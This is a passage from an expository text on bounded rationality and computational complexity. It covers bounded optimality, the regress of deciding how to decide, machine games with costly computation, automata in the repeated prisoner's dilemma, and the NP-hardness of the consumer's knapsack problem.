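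Complexity theorists avoid this kind of dependence by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do something similar. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, such as a tour problem with n cities. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

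V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is the machine M made k times faster. In other words, a faster machine is all that l needs to match any rival in the worst case. A version for memory gives l a machine with k times as much of it.

The definition speeds up the machine rather than giving the program more time. The two are equivalent for an ordinary algorithm, but an agent's program may determine when it stops, and the next letter arrives whether or not the program has finished.

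If a program is rewarded only for correct answers, and more for faster ones, the asymptotically bounded-optimal programs are exactly those whose worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best possible. Ordinary complexity theory is therefore a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. The problems in Blum's speed-up theorem have no asymptotically bounded-optimal program, because every program that solves one of them is slower than some other by more than any constant factor.

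### Doubling the time limit

The looser definition allows one program to handle every deadline. Russell and Subramanian build it from the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and run these in turn until the next letter arrives. In the three-rule example, no rule finishes within 1 second, the fast rule is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow rule is best for 8, so the combined program runs the fast rule twice and then the slow rule. It never uses the medium rule, because none of the time limits lies between 5 and 7 seconds.

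A machine four times faster is enough to make up for the wasted work. Suppose the deadline turns out to be T. One of the limits is at least T and less than 2T, and the program for that limit gives an answer at least as good as any program could give by time T. All the limits up to and including that one add up to less than 4T, so the faster machine finishes running their programs before the deadline.

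The faster machine reaches an answer quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The original machine, running the fast rule and then the medium one, reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. For deadlines spread evenly from 0 to 10 seconds, the combined program averages 0.55 on the faster machine. Most of that improvement comes from the hardware, since on the original machine the combined program averages only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. A designer who knew the distribution of deadlines could average 0.58 on the faster machine, so not knowing it lowers the average there by only about 0.03.

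The factor of four is tiny compared with the constants in Levin's search because the designer has already supplied the best program for each time limit, whereas Levin's search has to try every program. If the supplied programs are only asymptotically optimal, their constants multiply the four.

The combined program also needs a rule for when to stop. The mail sorter stops when the next letter arrives. If there is no deadline and delay has a fixed cost per second, the designer must set a target quality at which the program stops, which is similar to Simon's idea of a good-enough option. Russell and Subramanian leave aside deadlines that arrive without warning, such as a rival publishing first while a scientist is still polishing a paper.

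### Deciding how to decide

Finding the bounded-optimal program takes time too. An agent that searched for its own best program would need a good search method, then a good method for choosing that search method, with no obvious place to stop.

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, and the less the choice matters. Marvin Minsky named this Fredkin's paradox in "Fashion and Style", a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. Suppose the designer of a mail sorter compares two rules by testing each on sample letters. About 50 letters per rule will usually distinguish a quality of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Distinguishing 0.700 from 0.701 takes about 1.7 million per rule, for a gain of one letter in a thousand.

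Deciding when further thought is no longer worthwhile itself takes thought. Minsky suggests falling back on habit or style once we are fairly sure that more thought would waste time, but we still have to judge when that point has come. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) sets out this regress in the notation of the economist John Conlisk. P is the original problem, and F(P) is the same problem with the cost of solving P included. An agent that counts every cost must also consider F(F(P)), F(F(F(P))) and so on. Das says that most researchers who include the cost of deliberation stop at F(P) and assume that it is good enough.

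Lipman (1991) formalised the regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The rules determine which choice is better, but an agent who hasn't tested the number doesn't know. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both "prime" and "not prime" as possible, although one of them is logically impossible.

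Suppose the agent thinks the two answers equally likely. Either option is worth $100 on average. Testing the number first raises this to $150, because the agent can take the $200 when it is there and the $100 otherwise. The test is therefore worth up to $50. Suppose also that the test will cost either $30 or $90, and the agent thinks these equally likely. The average cost is $60, so the agent shouldn't run the test without knowing its cost. But it could find out the cost first and run the test only if it is $30. This brings a net gain of $20 half the time, so finding out is worth up to $10. The stakes fall from $50 to $10 here, but there is no guarantee that they always shrink faster than the cost of thinking about them.

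Lipman starts with the set of actions and adds every computational procedure for choosing among them. The agent may be unsure about these procedures as well, so Lipman adds every procedure for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. He asks whether the set ever stops growing. If it does, the final set contains every way in which the agent could improve its view of its own options.

The set does not generally stop growing after all the finite levels. A procedure that uses one computation from level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3 and so on belongs to none of them. Lipman continues the construction beyond the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory. He proves that the set eventually stops growing if there is a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty an agent can investigate with one computation. The levels are steps in the theorist's construction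 of the model, and the agent never works through them. In the finished model, the agent picks the option that seems best to it.

The theorem shows that economists can model an agent as limited and still assume, without contradiction, that it chooses the decision procedure it thinks is best. It doesn't give the agent a way to find a good procedure. Lipman says that the result is not constructive and that it takes the agent's perceptions as given, so the option that seems best may be a very poor one.

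### Leaving the search to a designer or to evolution

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer search once for the best program, which the agent then runs. This works well for the mail sorter, where 1.3 million steps of design can produce a program that sorts millions of letters. Das agrees that searching once makes more sense than searching for every decision, but objects that this only shifts the burden to the designer. For any reasonably complex task, he expects the best program to be extremely hard to find and hard to prove optimal. The designer also needs to know what the agent will face, and may be wrong about it.

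Das proposes using the best program known for a task and testing it on problems that are as realistic as possible. This standard depends on current knowledge, as does the virtual best solver in a SAT contest. He adds that an agent with many tasks may have to use a mediocre method for each, because a better one would take resources from the others.

Das considers it possible that evolution, rather than a designer, has made human brains nearly optimal for the environments they inhabit. But natural selection acts only on the variants that happen to arise, so the resulting program can be far from the best one the same brain could run.

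The best program for a machine exists whether or not anyone can find it, so the regress is a weak objection to bounded optimality as a standard. It is, however, a strong reason not to assume that a particular agent meets that standard.

### Resource-rational analysis and agent software

Cognitive scientists have made that assumption about people as a working hypothesis. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply bounded optimality, an idea from AI, to the human mind. A researcher states what the mind has to achieve, what operations it can perform and what resources they use, and works out which strategy makes the best use of them. The researcher then tests all these assumptions together by comparing that strategy with what people do. Some apparent errors of judgement may result from a method that saves time. Lieder and Griffiths stress that this standard, unlike perfect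 rationality, is "attainable by its very definition".

A researcher can make the observed behaviour look optimal by adjusting the assumed costs. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that for any pattern of behaviour, one can construct an objective that it optimises. Resource-rational analysis therefore explains most when researchers base the costs on separate evidence, such as measurements of how long a mental operation takes.

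In some recent models, the agent itself has to search for a program. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) treats people who learn a sequence as searching for a short program that reproduces it. The model limits both the length of the program they can keep and the amount of processing they can use to propose candidates. A learner may miss a program that would easily fit in memory, because a limited search is unlikely to find it.

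Work on AI agents has returned to the same ideas, because these systems choose what to do next as they run and can use large amounts of computation. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as software that pursues a goal with bounded resources, whereas an ordinary process executes a program. An operating system can cap the resources a process uses, but it has no representation of the process's goal, so it cannot determine whether continuing would justify the resources used. Foster proposes making resource budgets a basic part of agent software. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also counts choosing which computations to run as work, along with reading observations, storing results and updating beliefs. An agent under such a budget can still work out how best to decide, but doing so leaves fewer resources for the decision itself.

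## Games in which players pay for computation or have a limited supply

The mail sorter acts alone, but when several agents compete or cooperate, the best program for each depends on the programs the others run. Game theorists have added limits on computation in two ways. In work published in 1986, Ariel Rubinstein treated complexity as a drawback, which each player weighs against the benefit of a more elaborate strategy. A year earlier, Abraham Neyman had set a fixed limit on complexity, with no penalty for complexity within that limit.

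### A wager on a prime number

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, begin with a one-player game. The player receives a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or give up and take $1. A right answer wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1,000. If computation is free, the only rational choice is to work out the answer, however long the number is. Halpern and Pass expect most people to give up on a long number, because the cost of computing the answer would exceed the extra dollar.

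Suppose the number has 200 bits, or about 60 decimal digits. Only one in 69 odd numbers of this size is prime, so a player who always says "composite" is right almost 99% of the time. That player still loses about $12 on average, because each mistake costs $1,000. Answering pays more on average than giving up only if the player is wrong less than about once in a thousand answers.

Trial division checks whether the number is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, which takes about 10³⁰ divisions. The Miller–Rabin test is much faster. To test x, it writes x − 1 as d × 2ˢ with d odd, picks a random number a below x, and finds the remainder when aᵈ is divided by x. It then squares this remainder up to s − 1 times, dividing by x and keeping the remainder each time. If x is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is x − 1. For x = 15 and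 a = 2, d = 7 and s = 1, and 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 8. This is neither 1 nor 14, so the test shows that 15 is composite without finding a factor.

A composite number passes one round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 40 rounds with probability at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. A round takes about 200 multiplications of 200-bit numbers, at about 40,000 steps each, so 40 rounds take about 3 × 10⁸ steps. The table assumes a charge of one cent per billion steps. It counts each division as a single step, which favours trial division.

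| Method | Steps | Average payoff after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Give up at once | almost none | $1 |
| Always say "composite" | almost none | −$12 |
| Divide by 3, 5 and 7, then give up if none divides the number | 3 | $1.54 |
| Trial division to the end, on a prime | 10³⁰ | −$10¹⁹ |
| 40 rounds of Miller–Rabin | 3 × 10⁸ | just under $2 |

A player who knows only trial division should try a few small divisors and then give up, while one who knows Miller–Rabin should run it and answer. Both face the same problem and the same charge for computation, so the rational choice also depends on the algorithm. Primality testing is in P, but neither player can decide what to do from that fact alone.

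At this charge, running trial division to the end costs more than the extra dollar for numbers longer than about 73 bits. Always running all 40 rounds of Miller–Rabin costs more than a dollar for numbers of about 1,360 bits or more.

### Choosing a machine instead of an action

Halpern and Pass generalise the wager to what they call a machine game. Each player i chooses a Turing machine, which is an idealised computer running one program with unlimited memory. The machine receives the player's private information, called the player's type, and its output is the player's action. A complexity function C_i gives a number for each machine and input. This number can stand for running time, memory or program length, or for the effort of replacing a familiar program with a new one. Player i's payoff is

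u_i(t, a, c),

where t, a and c list the types, actions and complexities of all the players. In the wager there is one player, t is the number to test, a is the answer, and c is the number of steps. The payoff is the winnings minus c × 10⁻¹¹ dollars.

Because c covers every player, a player's payoff can depend on how fast the others compute. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) gives the example of a television quiz in which contestants must decide whether to think longer or try to buzz in before the others.

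In a Nash equilibrium of a machine game, no player can raise their expected payoff by switching to another machine while the others keep theirs. With one player, this means picking the best program, much as in bounded optimality. The players choose their machines before they learn their inputs. Otherwise, the best machine for a given prime would just print "prime", which is the stored-answer difficulty again.

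### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomising

John Nash proved that every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move with probability 1/3. A machine game may have no Nash equilibrium, as Halpern and Pass show with a version of rock-paper-scissors that slightly reduces a player's payoff for randomising.

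Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that randomising lowers a player's score by 0.01. Against an opponent who picks all three moves equally often, every move is worth 0 on average and randomising is worth −0.01, so it is better to play rock every time. Against any other opponent, some fixed move also does at least as well as any mixture, even before the deduction. Neither player will therefore randomise in an equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching, since paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so no pair of machines is an equilibrium.

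The same thing can happen without a direct charge for randomness. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and each later step reduces the player's payoff. A machine that tosses at most T fair coins can only produce probabilities that are whole multiples of 2⁻ᵀ, so it cannot produce exactly 1/3. It can come very close by tossing two coins and playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails it tosses again. If it plays rock after 10,000 tails in a row, an opponent who always plays paper gains only about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ per game. When both players use this machine, game theorists call the pair of strategies an ε-equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing.

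Halpern and Pass prove that a machine game has an exact equilibrium under these conditions:

- the players can receive only finitely many different inputs
- they choose from a finite set of non-random machines, or randomise over that set
- a program can compute the payoffs and probabilities to any desired accuracy
- randomising is free, so a player who picks a machine at random pays only for the machine picked.

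The proof treats each machine as a single move in an ordinary game, where Nash's theorem applies. The equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so the proof must also show that a Turing machine can produce them exactly. The machine can do this by tossing a coin for each digit of a random binary fraction until the digits determine which option to take. This takes finitely many tosses with probability 1, but no fixed number is always enough. The same is true of the two-coin method for rock-paper-scissors, which needs 8/3 tosses on average. Because the number of tosses has no upper limit, a charge that starts after 10,000 steps destroys the equilibrium.

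These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Halpern and Pass also describe a simplified version of serving in tennis, where the server chooses left or right and the receiver can try to predict the choice. Randomising takes effort, and the server can manage only a few real coin tosses. A pseudorandom generator expands them into a long sequence that no program within a given time limit can predict much better than chance. A receiver who guesses right 50.1% of the time gains an average of 0.2 points over 100 guesses. If the effort of predicting takes one point off the receiver's score, predicting isn't worthwhile, and neither player has a reason to change strategy. Such generators exist only if certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

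Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often for the serves to be random. Halpern and Pass attribute this to the effort of randomising well. But switching too often is a simple pattern, so their explanation also requires that using simple patterns takes receivers effort.

### Not knowing how long a program will run

These models assume that players know how much computation every machine uses on every input. A person who starts a long calculation often doesn't know when it will finish, or whether the method is correct. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) add this uncertainty in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. In their model, a state specifies how long each program runs, what it outputs, and whether the number is prime. As in Lipman's model, the agent may give some probability to mathematically impossible states,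 such as one in which 15 is prime.

In their example, the agent has to classify a number below 2⁴⁰. A right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. Using a program that takes more than 2²⁰ steps, about a million, lowers the payoff by 10. Suppose the agent is certain that its program is correct but gives it only a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. Running it is worth 10 − 10/3, or about 6.7, so the agent should run it. Now suppose that the program also has only a 2/3 chance of being correct, independently of its speed, and that a wrong answer loses 10. The answer is then worth 10/3 on average and the expected penalty for slowness is also 10/3, so running the program is worth 0 and the agent should pass.

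Information about how to compute can also be valuable. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, where each attempt to open the safe costs a thousandth of a cent. Finding the full combination by trial costs about $5.5 million on average, which is more than the secret is worth. Knowing the first 20 digits reduces the average cost to about $5, so those digits are worth almost $1 million. In standard decision theory, they would be worth nothing, because they reveal nothing about the secret.

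When players are charged for taking in information, their behaviour can look biased. Suppose a player must guess which of two equally likely claims is true, and each news report points to the right one with probability 0.8. A correct guess is worth 1, and each report she reads takes 0.02 off her payoff. If she decides in advance how many to read, the best number is five, which makes her right 94% of the time. Two more reports would raise this to 97%, but would take another 0.04 off her payoff. She therefore ignores all later evidence, like people who give too much weight to first impressions. Halpern and colleagues explain polarisation similarly. Two people who start with different leanings and stop reading once they are confident enough can reach opposite conclusions from the same sequence of reports.

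### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

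If both players know that the game lasts 100 rounds, and computation doesn't reduce their payoffs, they still defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect then. Cooperation in round 99 therefore can't be rewarded in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. Each player ends up with −300 instead of the 300 they would get if both always cooperated. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for much of the game.

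The 100-round game has so many possible strategies that writing down their number would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books, as Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. He and Rubinstein therefore restricted players to strategies that a finite automaton can carry out. An automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's latest move. Its size is its number of states. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, treats the automaton as an abstract description of a player's mental process, not as a device that anyone builds.

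The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects. If both players use it, each gets 300. The best reply to it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302.

An automaton needs at least 100 states to do this. The opponent cooperates in each of the first 99 rounds, so its moves give no information about the round number, and the automaton has to keep track of it through its own states. If it returned to an earlier state by round 100, it would keep repeating the cooperative moves that followed that state and would not defect in round 100.

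Defecting earlier doesn't help either, because it gains 2 in one round and loses at least 6 in the next, when tit for tat responds. So if both players have between 2 and 99 states, neither can improve on tit for tat, and cooperation throughout the game is an equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the range for a game of any length as 2 states up to one fewer than the number of rounds. Players who can't count to the last round effectively treat the game as endless, as *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) explains, and their lack of memory makes both better off.

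### Automata that can count

Most people can count to 100, so a cap of 99 states isn't a realistic limit. Neyman's result is much stronger, and the abstract of *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) describes the bounds as "possibly very large". *Computer Science and Game Theory* states roughly that if both automata in an n-round game have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, for some number k, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. For k = 3 and n = 100, the formula allows from 5 to a million states and gives an average above 2.67. But the theorem is about long games, so 100 rounds may be too few for it to apply.

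Automata with more than 100 states can count to the last round, so tit for tat alone no longer sustains cooperation. In the equilibrium strategies, the players instead make a short series of random moves that each has to remember, which takes so many states that too few remain for counting rounds. An automaton that fails to remember the series loses the benefits of cooperation.

This makes the result less convincing as an explanation of human behaviour, since people who cooperate in experiments don't seem to spend the first rounds filling each other's memory with random moves. Halpern and Pass object that the strategies are complex and need large automata, and *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises the approach for obtaining cooperation by "exhausting" the machine.

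Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that if both automata have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states in a game of n rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. An automaton of this size can compute a best reply because the opponent's moves before the last round can form only 2ⁿ⁻¹ different sequences. For 100 rounds the threshold is about 6 × 10²⁹ states. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, cooperation is possible even if only one of the two automata is below exponential size, provided that both have at least n states.

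Exponential size also matters when the players have opposed interests. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. Suppose a player with n states picks a random sequence of n moves and repeats it forever. An opponent with unlimited memory would soon learn the sequence and win every round. According to Neyman's survey, an opponent that is a larger automaton gains almost nothing in the long run if its number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with n. If it has more than about 2ⁿ states, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100, it can eventually win almost every round.

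### Charging for memory

Halpern and Pass offer a simpler explanation of cooperation, in which players can count the rounds but doing so lowers their payoff. Each player's machine receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory and incurs no penalty. Any machine that uses memory incurs a penalty of at least α. The players also discount the future, so a payoff in round m counts for δᵐ of its value, where δ lies between 0.5 and 1.

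A player facing tit for tat gains 2δᴺ by counting to the last round, N, and defecting there. If the charge for counting, α, is at least this large, the player does no better by counting. With δ = 0.9 and a charge of 0.01, tit for tat is an equilibrium in any game of 51 or more rounds. In a shorter game the gain exceeds the charge, so tit for tat is no longer a best reply to itself.

A player without memory could also defect at random in the hope of doing so in the last round, but would be at least as likely to defect for the first time before that round as in it. The loss from defecting too early outweighs the possible gain whenever δ is above 0.5 and the game has more than two rounds.

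If only one player pays for memory, that player uses tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. The tit-for-tat player loses 8 points in the final round, before discounting, but still does far better than under constant defection.

### Finding the best reply

All these results assume that players use the best machine, and Halpern and Pass say that their model doesn't count the computation needed to find it. They suggest that the model suits players who already know from experience how the available machines behave. In other cases, finding the best machine may be harder than playing the game.

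The search is easy against one known automaton. Working backwards from the last round, we can compute the highest total still available for each of the automaton's states and each number of remaining rounds. An opponent with 10 states in a 100-round game requires a table of only 1,000 entries. But 20 opponents with 10 states each have 10²⁰ combinations of states. Itzhak Gilboa showed in the 1980s that the problem is solvable in polynomial time for a fixed number of players, but NP-hard when the number can grow.

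Chen and Tang (2015), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, prove that even with only two players, it is NP-complete to decide whether any strategy can earn at least a given amount against an opponent whose program runs in polynomial time. The proof is a reduction from satisfiability. For example, an opponent might read a player's first moves as values for the variables of a formula, with "cooperate" for true and "defect" for false, and cooperate afterwards only if the values satisfy it. The opponent can check the values quickly, but to find the best reply, the player has to work out whether any values satisfy the formula.

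Chen and Tang show that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the opponent's memory is limited instead of its time, making it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. These results concern the worst case, and the best reply to a simple strategy such as tit for tat is obvious.

### Which complexity should players pay for?

The number of states in an automaton measures how many histories it can distinguish, not how long it takes to choose a move. An automaton with a million states still chooses each move by looking up one entry in a table. Trial division on a 200-bit number, by contrast, needs to store only a few hundred bits at a time but takes 10³⁰ steps.

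Memory also looks larger when measured in states than in bits. Counting to 100 takes 100 states, but a program can store the round number in 7 bits. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's threshold of 2⁹⁹ states corresponds to 99 bits, which is enough to record every move the opponent makes before the last round. However, a program that uses those bits in an arbitrary way might have to be extremely long.

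Whether a strategy is an equilibrium can depend on how its complexity is measured. In Rubinstein's model, players of an endlessly repeated game want a high average payoff and an automaton with few states. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If both play tit for tat, neither ever enters the defecting state. Either could remove that state and earn the same payoff with a one-state automaton that always cooperates. The other player would then do better by always defecting. Tit for tat is therefore not an equilibrium in Rubinstein's model, but it is one in Halpern and Pass's, where it counts as using no memory.

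Players can still cooperate under Rubinstein's charge for states if their automata use their defecting states during play. Suppose both automata start by defecting, switch to cooperation if the other also defected, and return to defecting if the other defects later. After one round they cooperate for ever, with an average payoff of 3. Always cooperating against this automaton earns 0, because the automaton stays in its defecting state, and always defecting earns 2.5. If each state reduces a player's payoff by less than 0.5, neither player will give up a state.

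Whether an algorithm meets a deadline can depend on what counts as a step. In Halpern, Pass and Seeman's example with numbers below 2⁴⁰, the deadline is 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) steps. Trial division by odd numbers takes at most about 520,000 divisions, so it finishes well within the deadline if each division counts as one step. If each operation on a single bit counts as a step, neither trial division nor 40 rounds of Miller–Rabin is sure to finish in time.

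Charging for every step causes another difficulty. If players always prefer a faster program with the same output, only the fastest one can be part of an equilibrium, and researchers have proved very few algorithms to be the fastest possible. Halpern and Pass (2010), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, suggest coarser charges, such as making the first T steps free. They also define robust equilibria, which remain at least approximate equilibria when players switch to computers that are faster by up to a given factor.

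Machine games share a weakness with resource-rational analysis, in that a theorist can choose the penalties for computation to fit the behaviour. Halpern and Pass note that a theorist can make any computable set of strategies an equilibrium by penalising all the others heavily enough. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be imperfect because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but the penalties still need separate evidence.

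They propose an experiment that could provide it for the prisoner's dilemma. One group of players would see a counter showing how many rounds remain, and another would not. If players cooperate because keeping count takes effort, those with the counter should defect more often near the end. If the counter makes no difference, another explanation becomes more likely, such as the one David Kreps and colleagues gave in 1982. In their model, players have no limits on computation but cooperate because each thinks the other might be committed to tit for tat.

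## A shopper with a budget: the knapsack problem in economic theory

Machine games deduct from a player's payoff for the computation she uses, but the standard economic theory of the consumer makes no such deduction. It assumes that a shopper buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford. When goods come only in whole units, finding that basket is NP-hard, because the knapsack problem is a special case.

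In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pack the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a given capacity. For a shopper, the weights are prices and the capacity is her budget. Suppose she has €50 and a shop sells one of each of these:

| Item | Value to her | Price | Value per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 60 | €10 | 6 |
| Chair | 100 | €20 | 5 |
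| Rug | 120 | €30 | 4 |

A natural heuristic is to buy items in order of value per euro until nothing more fits. With this rule, the shopper buys the lamp and the chair, worth 160 together, and has €20 left, too little for the rug. The best basket is the chair and the rug, which cost exactly €50 and are worth 220.

If the shop sold rugs by the metre, the heuristic would be optimal. She would spend her last €20 on two thirds of the rug and reach 240. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization* equates this version, the fractional knapsack problem, with the choice of a consumer whose utility is linear. With whole items, the heuristic doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. Given €100 and a choice between a €1 item worth 2 and a €100 item worth 100, a shopper who follows it buys the first and can't afford the second. She can fix this by comparing the heuristic's basket with the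 single most valuable item she can afford and taking the better of the two. She then always gets at least half the best value, because the heuristic's basket and the first item that doesn't fit are together worth at least as much as the best basket.

### Four ways to fill a basket

Exhaustive search checks every basket, of which there are 2ⁿ for n items, so 8 in the example.

Dynamic programming, the method behind Held–Karp, builds a table instead. Let V(i, b) be the highest value she can get from the first i items with b euros. She either leaves out item i or pays its price p(i) and gains its value v(i), so

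V(i, b) = the larger of V(i − 1, b) and v(i) + V(i − 1, b − p(i)),

where the second option requires that b is at least p(i). Three items and 50 possible budgets give 150 cells. The last cell compares 160, the best value without the rug, with 120 + V(2, 20) = 120 + 100 = 220. For three items, checking the eight baskets is quicker. For 40 items and the same budget, there are about 10¹² baskets and only 2,000 cells.

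Branch and bound, the method Simon described for integer programming, divides the baskets into groups and computes an upper limit for each group by allowing fractions of items. Baskets with the rug have a limit of 230, from the rug, the lamp and half the chair. Baskets without it have a limit of 160. The algorithm searches the first group, finds the basket worth 220, and discards the second group without searching it. But it can be slow on instances that look trivial. Suppose 40 items cost €2 each and are worth 2 each, and the budget is €39. The best basket has 19 items and is worth 38, but half an extra item always brings the limit to 39, so the algorithm can't discard any group until it has included or excluded about half the items. It has to examine more than a million groups, while dynamic programming fills 1,560 cells.

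An approximation scheme lets the user choose how close to the best value the result must be. If she accepts 99%, the algorithm takes 1% of the highest value of any affordable item, divides it by n, and rounds every value down to a multiple of the result. Rounding lowers a basket's value by at most 1% of that item's value. This is at most 1% of the best basket's value, because the best basket is worth at least as much as the item. For each possible total of rounded values, the algorithm records the cheapest basket that reaches it. The table has at most 100n³ cells, and halving the permitted error doubles that number. *Lower bounds on time-accuracy trade-offs for the 0-1 Knapsack problem* (1988) describes the best approximation algorithms known at the time as schemes with this kind of trade-off.

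| Method | 3 items, €50 | 40 items, €50 | 40 items, prices in millionths of a euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 8 baskets | 10¹² baskets | 10¹² baskets |
| Dynamic programming | 150 cells | 2,000 cells | 2 × 10⁹ cells |
| Approximation to within 1% | 2,700 cells | 6.4 million cells | 6.4 million cells |

### Why the problem is still NP-hard

The table has only 2,000 cells here, but the number of cells grows with the size of the budget, not with its number of digits. Stating prices in millionths of a euro adds only six digits to each number and makes the table a million times larger. Each extra digit multiplies the work by ten, so the running time of dynamic programming is exponential, not polynomial, in the length of the numbers.

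Long numbers matter because they can encode logic. The host of the dinner party wanted Ana or Ben to come, wanted Carla to come if Ana did, and didn't want both Ben and Carla. Consider a shop where each item's price equals its value:

| Item | Price and value |
|---|---|
| Ana comes | 100,100 |
| Ana stays away | 100,010 |
| Ben comes | 10,100 |
| Ben stays away | 10,001 |
| Carla comes | 1,010 |
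| Carla stays away | 1,001 |
| Three fillers | 100, 10 and 1 |

With a budget of 111,222, can a shopper get a value of 111,222? To match the first three digits, she must buy exactly one item for each guest. Each of the last three digits stands for one of the host's conditions and goes up by 1 for each of her choices that meets it. A filler can add only 1 to a digit, so the digit reaches 2 only if at least one of her choices meets that condition. "Ana comes", "Ben stays away" and "Carla comes" add up to 111,111, and the fillers add the remaining 111.

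The same translation works for clauses with three literals if each clause gets two fillers and a target digit of 3. A polynomial-time algorithm for the knapsack problem would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time. A formula with 40 variables and 170 clauses produces a budget with 210 digits, which is far too large for dynamic programming.

No shop has prices like these. A budget of €50 is 5,000 cents, so with 1,000 products the table has 5 million cells, which a computer can fill in a fraction of a second. If the values a shopper places on products add up, the NP-hardness of the knapsack problem is a poor reason to think that a computer couldn't find the best purchases within her budget.

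### Coffee or a car

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, give an argument that doesn't depend on long numbers. Every product in their proof costs 1, and the difficulty comes from how products combine. Suppose a shopper wants to make calls, send messages and play music. A phone does the first two, a tablet does the last two, and a music player only plays music. Her utility could be

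u = phone × (phone + tablet) × (tablet + player),

where each word stands for the number she buys. One unmet need makes a factor zero, so u is at least 1 exactly when the basket meets all three needs.

Deciding whether a given number of products can meet a long list of needs is NP-complete. With 100 products and money for ten, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ baskets of ten. A table of budgets doesn't help, because the value of a tablet depends on what else is in the basket. Gilboa and colleagues state that a huge number of baskets doesn't by itself make a problem hard, so they avoid the gap in Simon's 1976 argument.

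The theorem assumes that goods come in whole units and that the utility formula is part of the instance. If the shopper instead had a complete list of baskets with their utilities, she could find the best one in time proportional to the length of the list, but the list would be impractically long. If the formula never changed, the problem might be easy, as it is for a shopper who cares about only one good. Gilboa and colleagues reply that the formula contains everything she knows about what products do, so it has to change whenever new products appear. This reply is convincing for electronics, but less so for someone who buys the same groceries every week.

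Gilboa and colleagues' main example is John, who spends slightly over $3 every morning on a latte and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but believes he can't afford a car, even with financing at $99 a month. Mary points out that he could if he gave up the latte and the newspaper, and he buys the car. She has mentioned a basket he hadn't considered, without telling him anything new about cars or prices. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that economists can't assume that consumers optimise, and that even the best software would not enable consumers to avoid such oversights.

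John's mistake was to miss a single exchange of one habit for another, which a program could find by trying every such exchange. The theorem concerns the harder problem of finding the best basket. NP-hardness implies only that, if P and NP differ, every polynomial-time method fails to find it in some instances.

Gilboa and colleagues also predict that households will copy one another, because a good basket is hard to find but easy to evaluate once someone suggests it. Seeing one neighbour with a new arrangement should be enough, whereas if households copied out of conformism or doubts about quality, the number of neighbours would matter. The second prediction is that households will simplify the problem by dividing their income into categories such as savings, food and transport, then dividing each category further. This can produce mental accounting, in which people treat money as if it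 sat in separate accounts. For example, a shopper may buy a scarf as a birthday present when she would refuse to buy it on an ordinary day.
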